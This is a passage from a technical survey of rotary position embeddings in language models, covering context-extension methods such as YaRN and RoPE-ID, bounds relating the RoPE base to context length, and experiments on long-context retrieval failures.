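Gelberg and colleagues and Wertheimer and colleagues also used similar tasks. Following RULER, both asked for one fact among several similar ones. At twice the training length, Gelberg and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model answered 0.5 percent of questions correctly with YaRN, while Wertheimer and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model answered 62 percent correctly.

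Training length is one difference that does match the results. Gelberg and colleagues measured retrieval in models trained on sequences of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, while the other groups used 4,096 and 8,192. Qwen3-8B also fits the pattern, since it supports 32K tokens and kept a RULER score of 57 percent at four times that length. Training on longer sequences might lead heads to give the same content similar scores over a wider range of distances. But the experiments also differ in data, architecture and base, and none varied training length alone. Training the same model on sequences of 2K and 8K tokens, then testing YaRN with facts at different depths, would show whether training length is the reason.

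Gelberg and colleagues argue that the failure is inevitable. To keep slow pairs within the range of angles seen in training, any scaling method must slow them by at least the factor s, which changes the scores of heads that match content at long distances. They show this shift in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where YaRN barely changed a head that attends by position but moved much of the attention around a planted fact in a head that attends by content.

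Retrieval can still work even though the scores necessarily change. With s = 2, a match 6,000 tokens away gets the score it would have had at 3,000 tokens. If a head gives that content about the same score at every distance in training, the change does no harm. The harm depends on how much the head's score for the same content varies with distance, which can differ between models.

Even where YaRN retrieves distant facts, it becomes less reliable as the input grows. Zhong and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 7B with all three scaling methods and found that retrieval tended to fail where attention was most spread out. They then trained two versions with NTK-aware scaling on the same number of tokens, one in sequences of 4K and the other in sequences of 32K. The version trained on 32K sequences had more concentrated attention and found many more facts in inputs of about 64K. This is consistent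 with dilution, but attention may also spread out because the model cannot identify the right token. The longer sequences also trained the model on the scaled angles at greater distances, which could explain the improvement.

### What open models do

Developers of recent open models combine several of these changes. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3's developers raised the base during a stage of training on long sequences, then used YaRN for inputs beyond that length. Google's Gemma 3 also uses a larger base. Alibaba's later Qwen3-Next rotates only a quarter of the coordinates in its softmax attention heads, and Meta's Llama 4 omits rotation in every fourth layer. Kimi K3, from 2026, has no position encoding.

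Models that mix layers with and without rotation can still retrieve poorly. Gelberg and colleagues trained a small one whose rotating layers attend only to nearby tokens. At twice the training length, it found 26 percent of facts when asked for one among several, and 5 percent when asked for several at once.

Released models differ in so many ways that their results cannot show which change matters most. Wertheimer and colleagues ran a small controlled test of such a combination. They continued training their 1B models first on sequences of 32K tokens and then on sequences of 128K. At 128K, a standard model with YaRN scored 12 percent on RULER, a model with RoPE-ID scored 20 percent, and a model with RoPE-ID whose slower pairs were slowed further, as in YaRN, scored 29 percent. The combined model also scored highest at every shorter length.

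RoPE-ID had already removed the unseen angles before this training began, so slowing the rotations must have helped for another reason. Wertheimer and colleagues infer that the two methods correct different problems. The reason may be that a pair with a period of 2,048 tokens repeats its angles 64 times over 128K tokens, which makes distant positions hard to tell apart. Slower rotation reduces the repetition, and training on long sequences exposes the model to the new angles.

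## Is there a limit that no choice of frequencies removes?

A head in which every pair of dimensions rotates cannot keep the same preference between two keys at every distance, even if training covered every angle. Slower frequencies push this limit further out, but they make neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. In recent models the limit lies far beyond the training length, so it does not explain the sudden collapse at the training length. It explains how a model can fail to retrieve facts even when it has seen all the angles in training.

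### A smallest base for each length

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* starts from a modest requirement. On average, a key that resembles the query should score higher than a random key. Suppose the similar key is a copy of the query plus random noise. In each pair, the query's arrow and its copy start out aligned, so at distance Δ they are an angle Δθ apart. The pair then contributes the squared length of the arrow times cos Δθ, and the noise averages out. Whatever a random key contributes on average also appears in the similar key's score and cancels in the comparison. If every coordinate varies equally, with variance σ², the similar key's average lead before the division by √d is

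2σ² × (cos Δθ₀ + cos Δθ₁ + … ), with d/2 terms.

The sum shrinks as the distance grows, as it does for any query and key that start out aligned. The requirement holds up to a given length only if the sum is not negative at any distance up to that length. A larger base makes the pairs rotate more slowly and keeps more cosines positive, so each length has a smallest base that meets the requirement. The researchers found these bases numerically.

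| Length | Smallest base | Model trained at that length | Its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 16,000 | LLaMA 7B | 10,000 |
| 4K | 27,000 | Llama 2 7B | 10,000 |
| 8K | 84,000 | Llama 3 8B | 500,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1,000,000 |

An input of 128K tokens would need a base of 7.8 million, and one of a million tokens would need 510 million.

### Failed retrieval without new angles

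When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 32K-token sequences with a base of only 500, its slowest pair completed a turn in about 2,850 tokens, so no pair could reach an angle unseen in training. Perplexity stayed low even at 128K tokens, but the model could not retrieve information from inputs as short as 1K.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with a range of bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy on a line-lookup task fell sharply once the base dropped below about 640,000, as the table predicts. The model with a base of 200,000 had the best perplexity but very low accuracy. The researchers suggest that when a model cannot score distant matches above random tokens, it attends mostly to nearby text, which is enough to keep perplexity stable.

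Changing the base after pre-training might itself have damaged these models. To check, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100, on a trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The model could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens, far short of its training length.

Another experiment compared two versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned at 32K tokens with a different set of frequencies. Neither set produced unseen angles. The first set came from a base of 5 million. The second divided the 20 lowest frequencies by eight and reduced the rest by less. With the first set, the model answered 27 percent of the line-lookup questions correctly at 30K tokens, and the sum of cosines was never negative. With the second, it answered none correctly, and the sum was negative at 2,554 distances.

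Having seen every rotation angle in training is therefore not enough for retrieval. Li and colleagues argue that unseen angles and the lost preference for similar tokens are one problem, caused by slow pairs that turn too far on long inputs. The model with a base of 500 is evidence against this, because it has no slow pairs and still fails well within its training length.

### How strict is the bound?

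LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B both have a smaller base than the minimum in the table, yet they work at their training lengths. The researchers call the bound "not very strict" because stacked layers can carry information further than a single layer can.

Another reason is that real heads don't weight all pairs equally. The general form of the proof multiplies each cosine by the variance of the query in that pair. A head with all its query variance in the slowest pair of Llama 2 would keep a positive lead until that pair had made a quarter turn, at about 13,600 tokens.

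Trained heads can come close to this extreme. Wu and colleagues measured the differences between the scores of two keys in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. One pair of dimensions, which turns by only 31 degrees over 32,768 tokens, accounted for 92 percent of the total squared amplitude.

Raising the base can also make a model worse beyond its training length. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) trained small models with bases ranging from the training length to a million. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, perplexity was 21.49 with a base of 2,048 and 19.71 with a base of 500,000, but beyond the training length the smaller base did better. A large base leaves more pairs short of a full turn, so it protects distant matches only if training also covers the longer distances.

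### Why no rotating pair keeps a preference

Concentrating on slow pairs postpones the problem, but Barbero and colleagues argue that no rotating pair can carry content reliably at every distance. For any one pair and two keys, each key's contribution to the attention score is a wave in the distance from the query, and both waves have the same frequency. Their difference is also a wave of that frequency, so it is negative for half of every turn. The key that contributes more when both are close to the query therefore contributes less at some greater distance.

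Only a frequency of zero avoids this. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which some of the slowest pairs did not rotate, and validation perplexity improved slightly. They expected the change to help on longer inputs too, and later results support this. Hu and colleagues trained models with HoPE, the method by Chen, Lv and colleagues that stops the slow rotations, and these models retrieved facts from inputs far longer than their training length.

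Some trained models barely use the slowest rotations. Oka and colleagues stopped these rotations without retraining the models and measured perplexity on 4,096 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, stopping the slowest quarter of the dimension pairs left perplexity at 2.29. In Llama 2 7B, stopping the slowest tenth barely changed perplexity (2.54 against 2.58), but stopping a quarter raised it above 100. In Microsoft's Phi-3, stopping just a tenth raised perplexity from 2.84 to 46.

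### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

A real head adds up the contributions of many pairs, and Wu and colleagues define two ways this sum can fail. Let D(Δ) be the score of one key minus the score of another when both are at distance Δ from the query, and suppose D(0) is positive. One failure, semantic reversal, occurs at every distance where D(Δ) is negative, because distance alone has changed which key scores higher. The reversal rate is the share of distances in the input at which this happens.

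Positional insensitivity means that moving a key by one token hardly changes its score S. The measure is

g(Δ) = |S(Δ + 1) − S(Δ)| / U, where U = √(A₀² + A₁² + … ),

and the Aᵢ are the amplitudes of the pairs. A head is insensitive at a distance where g falls below a chosen threshold ζ.

Fast pairs cause the first failure but prevent the second. Only they can separate neighbouring tokens, because a shift of one token changes a pair's contribution by at most 2A sin(θ/2), where A is the pair's amplitude and θ is its rotation per token. In Llama 3, this bound is 0.96A for the fastest pair and about 0.0000025A for the slowest.

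Over a long input, however, the fast pairs act like noise in the comparison between two keys. Their sum averages close to zero and roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose the slow pairs give one key a steady lead of 1 point. The order reverses at about 0.2 percent of distances if the fast part of D has a combined amplitude (the square root of the summed squares) of 0.5, at 8 percent if the amplitude is 1, and at 24 percent if it is 2.

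A head that matches content can avoid most reversals by giving its fast pairs small amplitudes, but it then makes little use of those coordinates. This fits the finding in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that RoPE leaves some coordinates almost unused.

### Failure rates that approach one half

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the input grows, a head becomes no more likely to favour a near position than a much more distant one. A key that outscores another at one distance also becomes as likely as not to score lower at a different distance. Both failure rates approach 0.5. The paper also proves that a score can stay the same when a key moves to another position or when a different token replaces it.

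According to their analysis, a larger base helps a head distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions, so changing the base reduces one weakness only by worsening the other. They suggest that long-context models may need a fundamentally new way to encode order.

The limit of one half is plausible for any head in which every pair rotates. Once all the waves have turned many times and run independently, their sum is negative about as often as it is positive. In Llama 3 this would take many millions of tokens, because the slowest pair needs 2.6 million for a single turn. The proof also relies on an approximation that assumes no single amplitude dominates, which the measurements from the first layer of Qwen3-8B contradict.

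### The length bound

Wu and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the pessimistic result, allow for unequal amplitudes and derive a bound for finite lengths. A pair counts as fast over an input of M tokens if it turns by at least

Γ = 4π / ((1 − ρ)ε)

radians. Here ρ is the ratio between neighbouring frequencies, and ε, which must be below one half, is the error allowed in the average and variance of the fast part.

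If some one-token shift is to change D by at least ζ times its U, the combined amplitude of the fast pairs must make up at least this share of U:

(ζ − Γ√(d/2) / M) / R,

where R depends only on the frequencies and is about 1.7 for Llama 3. The required share grows with M. Meanwhile, more pairs become fast, so fewer remain to supply a steady lead. The lowest possible reversal rate therefore never falls as the input gets longer, and it can rise. The theorem concludes that beyond some length, either the two keys change order at more than a tolerated share of distances, or no one-token shift changes D by the required amount.

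The theorem has several conditions:

- Every pair in the head rotates, and the frequencies form a geometric series, as in ordinary RoPE.
- The query and the two keys stay the same at all lengths.
- The tolerated reversal rate is below one half.
- At each length considered, the reversal rate stays within a fixed error of the bell-curve estimate.
- The lower bound on reversals passes the tolerated rate somewhere among those lengths.

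Below the resulting length, the theorem does not guarantee that a head works.

This bound does not constrain Llama 3 at its training length of 8,192 tokens, where the proven minimum for the reversal rate is zero whatever thresholds one chooses. Even with the most permissive ε, a pair must make more than 21 turns to count as fast, and the slowest pair needs over 55 million tokens to do that.

For their measurements, Wu and colleagues replaced the constant in the proof with an empirical one about 100 times smaller, so that a pair counts as fast after roughly one full turn. This rule predicted the size of the fluctuations to within 1 percent in the first layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the theorem does not cover it. Even by this rule, Llama 3's slowest pair would become fast only at about 2.6 million tokens.

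The bound also disappears if part of the head does not rotate. Suppose the unrotated coordinates give one key a lead of 2 points and a fast pair adds a wave with an amplitude of 1. The lead never drops below 1 at any input length, and a one-token shift can still change it by almost a point. But the head still cannot tell a distant position from a near one, because the unrotated part is the same at every position and the fast pair repeats about every six tokens.

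### Forty-nine tasks

To find out which weakness matters in practice, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 49 task settings from nine benchmarks, with nominal lengths of up to 16K tokens. They recorded queries and keys during the tasks and calculated the scores the same tokens would have at every other distance in the input. For each model, they ranked the settings by reversal rate and by sensitivity to one-token shifts, then compared the two rankings.

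Reasoning tasks tended to rank as more prone to semantic reversal, and retrieval among many similar keys as more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.66. They differed most on finding the item directly before or after a target. This setting ranked among the three most prone to reversal for Qwen but in the lower half for Llama.

Input length explains part of this pattern. Ten reasoning tasks were tested at both 8K and 16K tokens. At 16K, all ten moved towards semantic reversal in Qwen, as the theory predicts, and nine did in Llama. Three other reasoning tasks, with only 500 tokens of context, ranked near the retrieval tasks. Length does not explain all of it, because reasoning and retrieval tasks still differ somewhat at 8K.

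Wu and colleagues then changed the fast components in 5 or 10 percent of the heads, without retraining. They weakened these components or stopped their rotation in settings prone to reversal, and strengthened them in the others. The best version they tried improved Qwen's accuracy in 31 settings, by up to 20 percentage points, and Llama's in 32, by up to 25 points.

The largest gains come from very few examples. The 20-point gain is from a counting task with 25 questions, where Qwen went from one correct answer to six, and the 25-point gain is from a task with 12 questions, where Llama went from none to three. Wu and colleagues chose the best of several strengths on the same questions they used to measure the gain, and they say that practical use would need fresh examples. A set of 150 questions about earlier conversation topics is more informative. The best setting raised Qwen from 58 to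 66 percent on that set and Llama from 74 to 80 percent.

Following the diagnosis sometimes made performance worse. On one multi-key retrieval task, it implied that Llama needed stronger fast components, but multiplying their contribution to the scores by 1.5 lowered accuracy from 83 to 80 percent, and multiplying it by 2.5 lowered accuracy to zero. Qwen found the item next to a target 50 percent of the time at the shortest length, and weakening the fast components, as the diagnosis implied, reduced this to between 25 and 42 percent. Fast components clearly affect these tasks, but the experiments do not establish that reversals or insensitivity caused the original errors.

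### Many heads and many layers

These theorems all concern the scores of a single head with fixed vectors. The length bound assumes that one head must both keep two keys in order and detect a shift of one token. A model can split these tasks between heads, and trained models largely do, using fast pairs for position and slow pairs for content. A content head that does not detect one-token shifts does no harm if another head tracks the previous token.

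Du and colleagues report that many heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limits in their experiments. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* reports a similar result. After fine-tuning at 32K with a base of 10,000, a model with 7 billion parameters could retrieve from almost exactly as far back as one with 2 billion. The extra heads and layers evidently did little to make up for a base that was too small.

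But models with well-chosen frequencies and long training sequences still retrieve a great deal. The 2025 Qwen3 model that Tang and colleagues tested scored 75 percent on RULER at 256K tokens. It would struggle to reach that score if its heads were close to guessing between relevant and irrelevant keys at that length.

### Do these limits explain the collapse at the training length?

Neither the base bound nor the length bound depends on the training length, so neither can explain why failure begins there. Llama 3 has a base of 500,000, and the base bound requires only 310,000 at 16K tokens. At that length the similar key should still score higher on average, but Llama 3 has already broken down.

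Models with the same base also fail at different lengths. Wertheimer and colleagues trained standard models on 4K-token sequences, using the same base as Llama 3. These models failed at 8K tokens, where Llama 3 works normally. If the frequencies alone set the limit, it would not depend on training.

The limits help explain why the fast-only models in the RoPE-ID comparison retrieved badly even within their training length. Reversals may also cause some of the errors that other models make within the length they support. For example, Zhang and colleagues improved key lookup in Llama 3.1 8B by remapping its positions to smaller distances. The remapping could have restored the correct key's lead where rotation had reversed it, but it could also have helped because smaller distances are more common in training. Measuring how often rotation reverses the correct key's lead over its strongest competitor,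 before and after the remapping, would help separate the two explanations.
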